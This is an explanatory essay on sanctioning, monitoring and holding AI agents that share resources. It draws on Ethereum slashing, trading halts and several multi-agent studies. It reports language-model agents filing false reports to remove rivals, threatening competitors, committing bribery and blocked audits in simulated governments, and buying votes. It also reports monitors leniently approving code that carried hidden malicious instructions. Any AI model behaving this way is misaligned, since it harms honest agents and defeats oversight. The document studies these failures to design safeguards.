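Slashing, the serious penalty, applies when a validator signs two contradictory messages, such as different blocks for the same place in the chain or conflicting votes. Anyone can check the two signatures, so the messages prove the offence. *STAKESURE* (2024) points out that no protocol can attribute a failure to make progress in the same way. When a vote doesn't arrive, the sender may have been offline, or somebody else may have blocked the message. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) gives the formal standard, accountable safety, which requires that if the chain's safety fails, cryptographic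 proof identifies at least a set number of the violators, and identifies an honest validator only with negligible probability. PeerReview similarly distinguished exposing a computer from suspecting it.

The software removes a slashed validator from service and locks its deposit for about 36 days, during which it pays the penalties for absence whatever it does. Halfway through, it also pays a surcharge that depends on how many others have offended. If B is the validator's balance, S the total balance of validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T the balance of all active validators, the surcharge is

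min(B, 3SB/T).

The table gives approximate current costs for a validator with 32 ETH.

| Offence | Cost |
|---|---|
| 36 days of missed votes | 0.05 ETH |
| Contradictory messages, nobody else offending | 0.06 ETH |
| The same, with 1% of all deposits slashed | 1 ETH |
| The same, with 5% slashed | 4.9 ETH |
| The same, with a third or more slashed | the whole deposit |

A single offender poses little threat to the network, but a large group signing contradictory votes could be trying to establish two conflicting versions of the record. The sanction therefore depends on the type of offence and the number of offenders. A validator's earlier conduct does not affect it, unlike in the ladders for repeat offenders in the previous section.

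According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the immediate penalty for slashing rose from 0.25 ETH to 1 ETH over the network's early upgrades. The specification for a later upgrade, *Electra*, cut it to 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, or 0.0078 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH. The same upgrade let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, one mistake could have cost a validator of that size 64 ETH. Kiln, a company that runs validators, describes the new rules as more permissive towards operator errors that do not threaten the network's security.

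### Who has paid them

By mid-May 2023, Ethereum's software had slashed validators 248 times, 230 of them for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory blocks. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports that 81 per cent of these slashings came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. In June 2026, Rated's *Slashings* listed 573 slashed validators across 151 incidents.

Almost none of these slashings seem to have been attacks. Benjamin Edgington writes in eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the network, that as far as anyone can determine, all but one came from an operator who ran the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, an intermediary that passes blocks to validators. Rated's count does not list causes, so the exact share of operator error is uncertain.

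The larger incidents fit the same description. In early 2021, an operator called Staked lost 75 validators to slashing after a change it had made to improve performance, as The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* reported. In September 2025, Ethereum's software slashed about 40 validators in one day. SSV Network, whose own software some of them used, blamed outside operators for how they handled their signing keys. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a core Ethereum developer gave much the same explanation in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

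These validators all broke the rule, so they were not strictly false positives, but a system meant to stop attackers has mostly punished careless people. The large cut in the immediate penalty was therefore sensible, and Edgington had argued for removing the penalty entirely. The record is much weaker evidence about deterrence, since attacks may be rare because of the penalties or because few validators would gain from one. The heavy surcharge has also barely operated. The largest incident in Rated's count involved 77 validators. With 500,000 validators of equal size, each of the 77 would have owed a surcharge of about 0.05 per cent of its deposit.

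The mild treatment of absence also makes it easier for validators to gain by withholding blocks. Blocks supply the random numbers that decide who will propose later ones, so a validator can sometimes improve its own chances by withholding a block. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) proposes a penalty for missed blocks that is close to zero early in a round, rises towards the end, where withholding helps most, and grows further when one participant misses several. A flat penalty would charge small operators in full for each of the roughly 1 to 2 per cent of turns they miss by accident.

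The cluster could copy only part of this. An agent that signs two different job logs for the same hour has given proof of its own offence, so the operator could take part of its deposit automatically. Scheduling 60 units leaves only high meter readings, which are not proof of that kind, so it needs the slower ladder. A surcharge for group offences would also be risky. If all twenty agents ran on the same model and an update made them overschedule together, their companies would pay the highest surcharge for an innocent fault. But the surcharge would also give each company a reason to choose a different model from its neighbours.

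### Agents that do not remember a sanction

The firms in the market experiment kept notes and read a new status notice every round, but many agents do neither. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge by submitting, reviewing and disputing entries. Johnson points out that an agent without memory may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. A warning can't influence such an agent, so the surrounding system has to enforce any restriction by limiting what the agent can do.

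Johnson's ladder starts with warnings, moves through rate limits and loss of privileges, and ends with a ban. He expects it to deter agents that keep records and operators that pay attention, and to limit the damage from the rest. Agents and operators can look up their standing at any time. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. Ignorance of a sanction is no defence, which is reasonable for operators because they can set up an automatic check.

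On the cluster, the operator could include an agent's standing in its reply to every job submission, but the agent might lose that information in a later summary. The operator therefore also needs a limit that works without the agent's cooperation. Suppose a sanction reduces an agent's allowance to 40 units and the operator stops its jobs once its draw reaches 60. An agent that has forgotten the sanction then cannot draw more than 60 units. If draws still vary with a standard deviation of 10, an agent that complies by averaging 40 units will be interrupted in about 2 per cent of hours.

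Penalties can work on software that doesn't learn from them, because its operator can change how it runs. After 75 slashings of its Ethereum validators in 2021, Staked called the episode an "expensive lesson" and stopped new machines from acting for validators until those machines had caught up with the chain.

### Quarantine for agents that malfunction

Johnson's system would quarantine a malfunctioning agent rather than punish it straight away. Quarantine reduces the weight of the agent's votes and moves its submissions to a low-priority queue, but does not count as a step on the ladder. The operator can request quarantine by reporting a fault, and the agent regains its full role once it works again. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, it moves to the ordinary ladder, because reviewers would otherwise keep wasting effort on it.

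The system decides which agents to quarantine from the pattern of their errors. It treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and a consistent bias related to the quality of the entries as a sign of bad intent. This test could easily go wrong, because a program that submits every job twice overruns in the same direction every time, as a cheat would. Ethereum's duplicated validators also produced the exact pattern that the slashing rules associate with an attack. And a deliberate cheat could add random errors to look broken.

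Companies that cheat have less reason to pretend they had a fault if quarantine takes away at least as much as they gained. For example, ten hours at 60 units could be followed by ten hours at 40. A company with a real fault would lose the same amount, but it would also have received the extra units, and it would avoid a mark on its record.

Johnson's simulation does not show whether his sanction ladder or his quarantine works. He ran 100 scripted agents, a tenth of them prone to malfunction, for 500 rounds, and repeated each setting 30 times. No agent accumulated enough violations to receive even the first sanction, so removing the sanctions changed nothing. Johnson suggests that his thresholds may have been too lenient, or that the reputation system had already dealt with the misbehaving agents. He did not test quarantine separately. His tables list a false-positive rate for sanctions of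 3.3 per cent in one scenario and 6.8 per cent in the other, which cannot be right if there were no sanctions. The 3.3 per cent figure also appears for the version with sanctions switched off.

The reputation system reduced the voting weight of agents whose past votes had disagreed with the outcome, which amounts to a gradual restriction without any finding of fault. Without the system, the share of accepted entries that were good fell by 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario and by 6.9 points in the harsher one. However, the system scored each vote mainly by whether it matched the weighted majority, so an honest agent that was often right when most others were wrong would also have lost influence.

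## Who monitors and reports, and how that power is abused

The flaw in Johnson's scoring of votes shows that a system for judging participants can harm honest ones by accident. Some participants will also abuse such a system deliberately. On the cluster, the operator has so far read the meter, judged the alarms and imposed the fines. The companies could instead report one another or bring in an outside auditor.

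| | Central monitor (the operator) | Peer reporting (the companies and their agents) | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | every agent's hourly draw, but little of what happens on company machines | whatever participants notice in their dealings with one another | a company's own files in depth, but only for the hours sampled |
| Cost | meters and staff, shared by all | cheap to file, but somebody has to check the reports | the highest cost per check |
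| Conflict of interest | fine income, and large customers it wants to keep | rivals gain when a competitor leaves | depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| If it fails | nobody is watching | other reporters remain, unless they collude or stay silent | the gap lasts until the next audit |

These conflicts of interest can be large. With the alarm at 70 and a fine of 74, an operator that kept the fines would collect about 800 a day from honest agents' false alarms alone. Dividing the fines among the other companies removes that income, but the operator may still overlook violations by its biggest customer. The companies are also rivals, and excluding one frees 50 units an hour, or 2.6 for each of the others, even if the excluded company did nothing wrong. An auditor has no such stake, but one hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The companies could assign auditors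 by lot and pay them from a common fund.

A regime can use all three. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, while OpenAI had failed to act adequately on its earlier alerts. An agent might also report its own company. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to do this in the public interest, provided the system verifies reports and protects against false ones. Such a report could expose a falsified job log that no meter would reveal. But the company controls its agent's instructions, so the operator can't count on such reports.

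### Leaving the punishing to others

The enforcer bears the burden of enforcement, while everyone shares the benefit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because getting participants to punish is itself a cooperation problem.

Suppose one agent will overschedule by 10 units for another ten hours unless somebody reports it. A report would save the other nineteen companies 300 in total, or about 16 each. If gathering the evidence costs a company 20, none of them gains by reporting. If it costs 5, each would rather report than let the overrun continue, but would prefer another company to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all nineteen behave alike, each has about a 6 per cent chance of reporting, and there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody does. If only two companies were affected, and each stood to lose 16, the chance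 that neither reports would be 10 per cent.

Punishing can be riskier than reporting, since the target may retaliate. One solution is to pay those who do it, as the Japanese villages Ostrom studied paid their guards. Another is to require each agent to periodically review another chosen at random. A salaried central monitor also works if the companies can trust it. But paying for reports encourages false ones, and competitors already have a reason to file them because they benefit when a rival is removed.

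### False reports against competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (ICML 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested how competing language-model agents use a reporting system in three simulated settings.

| Setting | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | posts an advertisement | a point for each of 64 simulated users who prefers its post | Meta's advertising policies |
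| Chatbot competition | answers the same request as one opponent | a point if it wins more votes from five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | a point per fish, until the stock collapses | a United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made the others with three different prompts. The first told the agent to win at all costs, the second also hinted that it could use the rules to remove competitors, and the third told it outright to file reports for that purpose. They tested each of the four kinds of bad agent in all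 three settings, with eight random seeds per combination.

Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a removed agent earned nothing more. At first, every report removed its target. The trained bad agents then filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. One of them reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition" before reporting the seller of a similar product. A few also threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to help report them.

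In the fishery, the same trained agents mostly reported real violators. Overfishing by one agent reduces the catch of all the others, so an accurate report there is worth more than a false one. On social media, by contrast, any competitor's departure leaves more votes for the rest. Agents prompted only to win filed false reports in the fishery too, so many that most agents were gone within three rounds.

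The cluster has features of both settings. Excluding an agent that schedules 60 is worth about 4.2 an hour to each of the others, 2.6 from the freed capacity and 1.6 from shorter delays. Excluding an honest agent is still worth 2.6, so a company has a strong reason to make false reports unless it loses something by making them.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

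1. Naive removes the target of every report.
2. Checked passes each report to a verifier, a very small language model that reads the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. The verifier gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 leads to removal. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
3. Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. An honest mistake therefore costs as much as a deliberate lie.
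4. RepVote gives each reporter a reputation that rises with accepted reports and falls with rejected ones, and calls the verifier only when reporters with enough combined reputation accuse the same agent.
5. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's reputation by more than the last.

In RepVote, a reporter with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

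ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target once that score reaches 2/3. The system then updates the reputations of all the agents that contributed to the score and resets it to zero. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but two agents with reputations of 1/3 must report the same target to trigger one.

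An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. Multiplying f by a penalty factor k means the agent needs more true reports to offset each false one. EscRepVote weights the first false report by k, the second by 2k, the third by 3k and so on, which replaces f with kf(f + 1)/2. The table applies the three formulas to an agent with three valid and three false reports, with k = 3. The last column gives the most false reports an agent could include among 300 without its reputation ever falling below 2/3.

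| Update | Reputation | Further valid reports needed to return to 2/3 | Most false reports in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 5/9 = 0.56 | 3 | 100 |
| Asymmetric | 5/15 = 0.33 | 15 | 42 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 5/24 = 0.21 | 33 | 9 |

Under the escalating formula, a reporter that keeps making false reports at any steady rate eventually loses all its influence, even if it is honest and the false reports are mistakes. If the verifier rejects one in twenty of an agent's reports, the agent can no longer trigger a check alone after about 120 reports. Few agents would make that many reports in a 15-round simulation, but a regime that runs for years should let old false reports expire.

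### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of bad agents and the share of good agents that each mechanism had removed after each round. Their score compares the two shares, and a score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of figures below are for the trained bad agents.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of all 12 scores | Times ranked first |
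|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

No mechanism ranked first in all 12 combinations. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of them and never performed close to random. Backfire ranked first more often, but only against agents whose prompts hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports. Those agents lie so often that removing liars removes most of the agents. With the trained agents in the chatbot setting, Backfire did worse than chance. EscRepVote is therefore the better choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, though in one it used 71 per cent more.

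Small differences between these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated EscRepVote with the same settings and half as many seeds, its marketing score was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

More basic reasons for caution are that real companies are rarely simply good or bad, and that far fewer than half are likely to be bad. When bad agents are rarer, a smaller share of removals is correct, as with the meter's alarms. If a mechanism is three times as likely to remove a given bad agent as a given good one, 75 per cent of its removals are correct when half the agents are bad, but only 14 per cent are when one in twenty is bad. However, there would also be fewer false reports with fewer bad agents.

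Language models served as both the verifier and the judge that decided which agents had really broken the rules. The judge missed violations in 20 to 24 per cent of the agents that a stronger model considered guilty, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. The experiment included no agents that tried to deceive the verifier. An agent that succeeded would remove an innocent rival and gain reputation for doing so.

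Removal was the only sanction, so the experiment can't show whether warnings or temporary limits would work better. EscRepVote escalates a reporter's loss of influence but never removes an agent just for lying, so it isn't a sanction ladder like the one in the Cournot market. On the cluster, the operator could use reputations to decide which agent's scheduling files to inspect first, and base any sanction on what the files contain.

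### When agents hold the power to govern

Reputation weighting limits dishonest reporters but not dishonest officials. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. They compared three systems of 21 to 28 agents each: a "communist" system that concentrated power in a central executive, a "socialist" one with an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and a "federal" one that separated the executive, legislature and courts. None of these represents a real country. The study tested six models, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and system. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the transcripts, in segments, for abuses such as bribery, theft and blocked audits.

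The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one such failure.

| Model | Central executive | Elected parliament, mixed economy | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Severe corruption was less common in GPT-5 mini and Claude. It occurred in 50, 10 and 17 per cent of GPT-5 mini's runs under the three systems, and in 10, 0 and 40 per cent of Claude's.

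Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except where failures are near universal, the structure of government matters more than the model. The figures support this only weakly. Under the elected parliament, the rate ranges from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the model, and Claude did worst under the system with the most formal checks. With ten runs, a measured rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The systems also differ in their number of agents and their economies, so the results can't isolate the effect of dividing power.

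The absolute rates are probably too high. A single flagged segment marks a whole run as a failure, and each run has roughly 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean segments, it would mark nearly four in five clean runs as failures. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru compared the judge with people on 200 segments and found that 82 per cent of its flags were correct, which does not rule out an error rate of that size. They state that simple safeguards helped in some settings, but their comparison of safeguards lists every row as "not run".

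In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a manager whose job is closer to that of the cluster's operator. Five agents played a public goods game in which one of them, the manager, could see every contribution and spend tokens to punish or reward. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. Having a manager helped, as Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 per cent of cases without one but always did so once a manager could punish it.

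Some models also offered private favours in exchange for votes to become manager. When the manager had no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus did this. When the manager received 5 extra tokens a round, five of the six models did (all but GPT-4o), and Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns. But groups managed by Claude, which made many such offers, were among the highest earning, so these deals did not always mean bad management.

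Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups made up of one model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. The challengers split the opposing vote, so a run-off between the top two candidates might have produced more changes.

When agents could not tell who had punished them or why, the share of promises about contributions that GPT-4o broke rose from zero to 2.4 per cent, and Grok's rose from zero to 4.3 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times and give no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance. The findings on salaries and elections are clearer, and they suggest that whoever runs the cluster's sanctions should serve a fixed term.

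### Separating detection, decision and punishment

If one body detects deviations, judges them and imposes the sanctions, anyone who corrupts it can punish an innocent company or protect a guilty one. Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of any other. Having one body detect deviations and another judge them cuts the chance that an innocent company can be framed from 10 to 1 per cent, because both bodies would have to be corrupt. But it raises the chance that a guilty company can be protected from 10 to 19 per cent, because either body could do so alone, by hiding the evidence or dismissing the case.

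A second detector that can bring cases independently reduces the chance of protection to about 11 per cent and raises the chance of framing only to about 2 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the body that decides. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, addresses part of this risk. Agents make the detailed rules, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. If the judges fail to act on a warning, the software freezes the suspect activity anyway. The system also commits each record before anyone evaluates it, so nobody can invent evidence afterwards. But an automatic freeze gives more power to whoever raises the warning, so on the cluster it should be a short provisional hold that the company can challenge.

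Splitting the decision itself among several bodies can be a mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose single action passes a firewall, an identity check, a device check and a data check, none of which covers the agent's whole plan. It recommends one decision point with access to all the evidence, and separate systems that only carry out its decisions. On the cluster, the operator and an auditor could both gather evidence, a panel of companies with no stake in the case could decide, and the scheduler could apply the sanction.

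Separating duties works only if the bodies that hold them are independent of each other. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites an industry warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. The registry of owners should therefore cover the agents that monitor and judge as well as those that use the cluster.

### Monitors built on different models

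Using one model for both the agent and its monitor creates a more basic problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in its source files. The effect was weaker or absent for actions produced by another model or a person, and telling a model that it was the author did not alone cause the effect. A monitor should therefore at least start from a fresh conversation, even if it uses the same model as the agent.

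A fresh conversation does not remove mistakes that models share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models acting as judges go wrong on the same cases. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, as the average correlation between two leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when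 their designs and developers differ.

Adding weaker models helped more. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On the standard test, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On a second test, about safety, it was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 68.0 per cent. The judges in these tests compared pairs of answers, so the correlations may be different when they judge whether an agent broke a resource limit.

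The cluster's operator also has the meter's readings, which do not depend on a language model. The meter's errors have little to do with why a model might misread a job log, so a high average draw combined with a model's finding of false declarations is stronger evidence than the same finding from two similar models.

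## Choosing among intrusiveness, speed and false positives

An operator that waits for better evidence makes fewer mistakes, but the overrun continues while it waits. The operator can shorten the wait by monitoring each company more closely, but the companies will resist this. For the cluster, this trade-off can be stated exactly.

Suppose the operator averages n hourly readings, each with standard deviation σ, to detect an overrun of d units. The alarm threshold lies above an honest agent's average and, ideally, below a deviating agent's. Let z<sub>a</sub> and z<sub>b</sub> be those two distances, measured in standard deviations of the average. A larger z<sub>a</sub> means fewer false positives, and a larger z<sub>b</sub> means fewer missed deviations. The two distances add up to the gap between the averages, so

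z<sub>a</sub> + z<sub>b</sub> = d√n/σ.

Moving the threshold lowers one kind of error and raises the other. To lower both, the operator has to wait longer (a larger n) or get evidence with less noise (a smaller σ). The table shows the formula's results for an overrun of 10 units.

| Standard deviation of each reading | Hours | False positives | Missed deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.3% | 84% |
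| 10 | 4 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 16 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The last row shows the benefit of more intrusive access. If the job logs let the operator predict running times well enough to halve the variation in the readings, four hours of readings would be as good as sixteen. But each company would have to reveal what kind of work it does.

A better test can also save time without any new access. Wald's sequential test reaches the error rates in the fourth row in eight or nine hours on average, but no test using the same readings can be faster on average. The operator also has to decide which error matters more. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for predicting from an agent's steps whether its task will fail, caps the rate of false alarms, but users could cap the rate of missed failures instead.

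Making false accusations much rarer adds relatively little time to detection. In the betting test of Gauthier and colleagues, the bound on detection time grows only with the logarithm of the alarm threshold. On the cluster, making a false accusation ten times less likely adds about 4.6 hours to the wait, or a little over one hour if the standard deviation is 5. The extra wait is worthwhile when harm builds up slowly, but not when an agent can do all the damage in a minute.

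### Holding an agent without judging it

A provisional hold is a reversible restriction that limits harm while somebody establishes the facts. It involves no finding of fault, so it can rest on weaker evidence than a sanction.

How much weaker depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let P be the probability that the agent is deviating, C the cost of holding an honest agent, and H the harm that a hold averts if the agent is deviating. The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − P)C if the operator imposes the hold and PH if it does not. The hold is therefore worthwhile when

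P > C/(C + H).

An honest agent on hold for an hour loses work worth 50, and stopping an agent that schedules 60 spares the others 30. A hold is therefore worthwhile only if P exceeds 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If one agent in twenty is overscheduling, 69 per cent of the sixteen-hour alarms are correct, which is enough for a hold. Only 27 per cent of the hourly alarms are correct, which is enough only for a warning or a closer look at the job log.

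If the overrun threatened to crash the cluster at a cost of 5,000, the bar would fall to about 1 per cent and either alarm would be enough. This assumes that deviation is fairly common. If agents overschedule in only one hour in a thousand, 0.7 per cent of the hourly alarms are correct, which is below even that bar.

Courts face the same choice when someone asks for an order before trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the American appeals judge Posner (1986) stated the rule for granting such orders as a formula that counts only irreparable harm. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which wanted the court to keep the contract in force until the trial. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the maker was insolvent and could not have paid damages later. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to cover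 the maker's losses if the order proved wrong.

In the cluster, a deposit of 300 covers ten hours of harm from an agent scheduling 60, so during those hours H includes only harm that money cannot repair, such as a missed deadline. Compensating agents for mistaken holds lowers C. A company that asks for a hold on a rival could post a bond to fund this compensation, which would also discourage false reports. Posner warned against treating the formula as a "quantitative straitjacket", since judges usually can't put figures on these harms. The operator can estimate P from the meter but would largely be guessing at the cost of a crash.

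The formula also ignores the permitted work that a deviating agent loses while on hold. This omission is hard to defend if the overrun came from a job that ran twice by mistake. A hold that removes only the excess is fairer and can be justified with less evidence. Suppose the operator stops an agent's jobs for the rest of the hour once its draw reaches 60. An honest agent loses 0.83 units of work an hour on average, while an agent scheduling 60 loses 4, which saves the other agents about 12 units. The bar is then 0.83/12.83, or about 6.5 per cent, so a single hourly alarm would be enough evidence.

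When the possible harm is great, an operator needs less evidence to justify a hold, but not to justify a sanction. A hold has to come before the damage, whereas a fine can still deter a week later, so the operator can wait for the job log and the company's reply before imposing one. OpenAI's pause of models that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack was acceptable only as a hold.

Holds can turn into punishments if nobody has to end them. *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, is a good model for preventing this. A broker who reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting an elderly or impaired customer may hold a payment or trade, but must start a review immediately and generally give notice within two business days. The hold expires after 15 business days. The broker can add 10 more if the review supports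 the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a regulator or court. On the cluster, these periods could be hours instead of days.

A company may be able to end a hold early by proving that it has repaired its agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to this kind of check. Its example tests whether an agent still passes 90 per cent of its trials or has slipped to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of failing a good agent and a 10 per cent chance of passing a bad one. Wald's test needs about 54 trials on average, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of trials.

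### Three regimes

The table sets out designs for three kinds of regime. The costs for the second and third are invented.

| | Shared cluster | Marketplace of selling agents | Agents that control live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken hold (C) | 0.83 an hour | 9,000 | 50 |
| Harm averted (H) | 12 an hour | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Bar for a hold | 6.5% | 90% | 0.05% |
| Access | hourly meter, hashed job logs, random inspections | bids and sales; owners' records go only to an auditor, in a dispute | every critical action before it runs, with its authorisation and any written reasoning |
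| Alarm rule | CUSUM with a threshold of 50 | 5% chance of ever accusing any honest seller, plus a second kind of evidence | any one suspicious action |
| First response | cap the draw at 60 for a day | hold the disputed payment while the seller keeps trading | block the action and suspend the agent's power to make changes |
| Human review | before any fine | before any restriction on the seller | within 30 minutes of each hold |
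| Appeal | afterwards, using the job log, with refunds | before exclusion takes effect | the same day, with compensation for mistaken holds |

On the cluster, the first response can be automatic because it does little harm. If each agent starts to overschedule about once a year, the operator will get about 20 correct alarms and 187 false ones a year. About 10 per cent of alarms are therefore correct, which is enough to justify the cap but far too few to justify a complete hold. An honest agent gets a false alarm once every 39 days on average and loses work worth about 20 each time.

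In the marketplace, a seller shut out for a week may permanently lose customers, and its rivals gain from its absence. The operator can usually repair harm from misconduct with a refund, so it has time for a slow test. As under the FINRA rule, it should hold the suspicious payment and leave the rest of the account alone. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* similarly recommends closer scrutiny for weak suspicions, restricted communication for moderate ones, and sanctions only for strong ones. To test a suspicion of collusion, the auditor can rerun the agents with their communication disrupted and see whether they still coordinate.

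The third regime covers agents that can, for example, delete customer databases or switch parts of an electricity grid. At a bar of 0.05 per cent, nearly 2,000 mistaken holds are acceptable for each one that prevents the damage. Detection afterwards is too late, so the system has to block a suspicious action before it runs. People can't be the first line of defence, because oversight can become overloaded faster than they can intervene. Reid and colleagues list this problem among the failures of multi-agent systems. But sudden interruption can also be dangerous. If an agent is halfway through switching a power line, C may be as large as H, so the parties need to agree in advance on a safe state for the system to return to.

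### What trading halts show

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic holds. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give traders time to assess the news. The US history of these breakers, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), is largely a series of corrections to the thresholds. The first rules, in 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12 per cent. By 1996, prices had risen enough that 250 points was only about 4.5 per cent. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came at a fall of about 4.5 per cent. When trading resumed, the index fell to the next trigger.

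The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, the lowest at 10 per cent. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices fell 9 per cent and rebounded without a halt. The current rules, from 2012, pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and close the market for the day at 20 per cent.

In March 2020, the 7 per cent trigger stopped trading on four days. The index fell further after every halt, to between 8 and 12.2 per cent down, but never reached 13. The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC, which regulates the exchanges, found no apparent harm but considered the evidence of calming inconclusive, because three of the halts came so soon after opening that there was no earlier trading to compare, and prices usually become less volatile after the opening anyway.

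In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that lasted four days. A 5 per cent move in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. Both triggers tripped on 4 January and again on 7 January. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported that the market closed after 13 minutes on 7 January, apparently not counting the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said the rule's negative effect had outweighed the positive, but denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump.

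The thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) noted that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. The thresholds were also too close together. After the first pause, a further move of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry.

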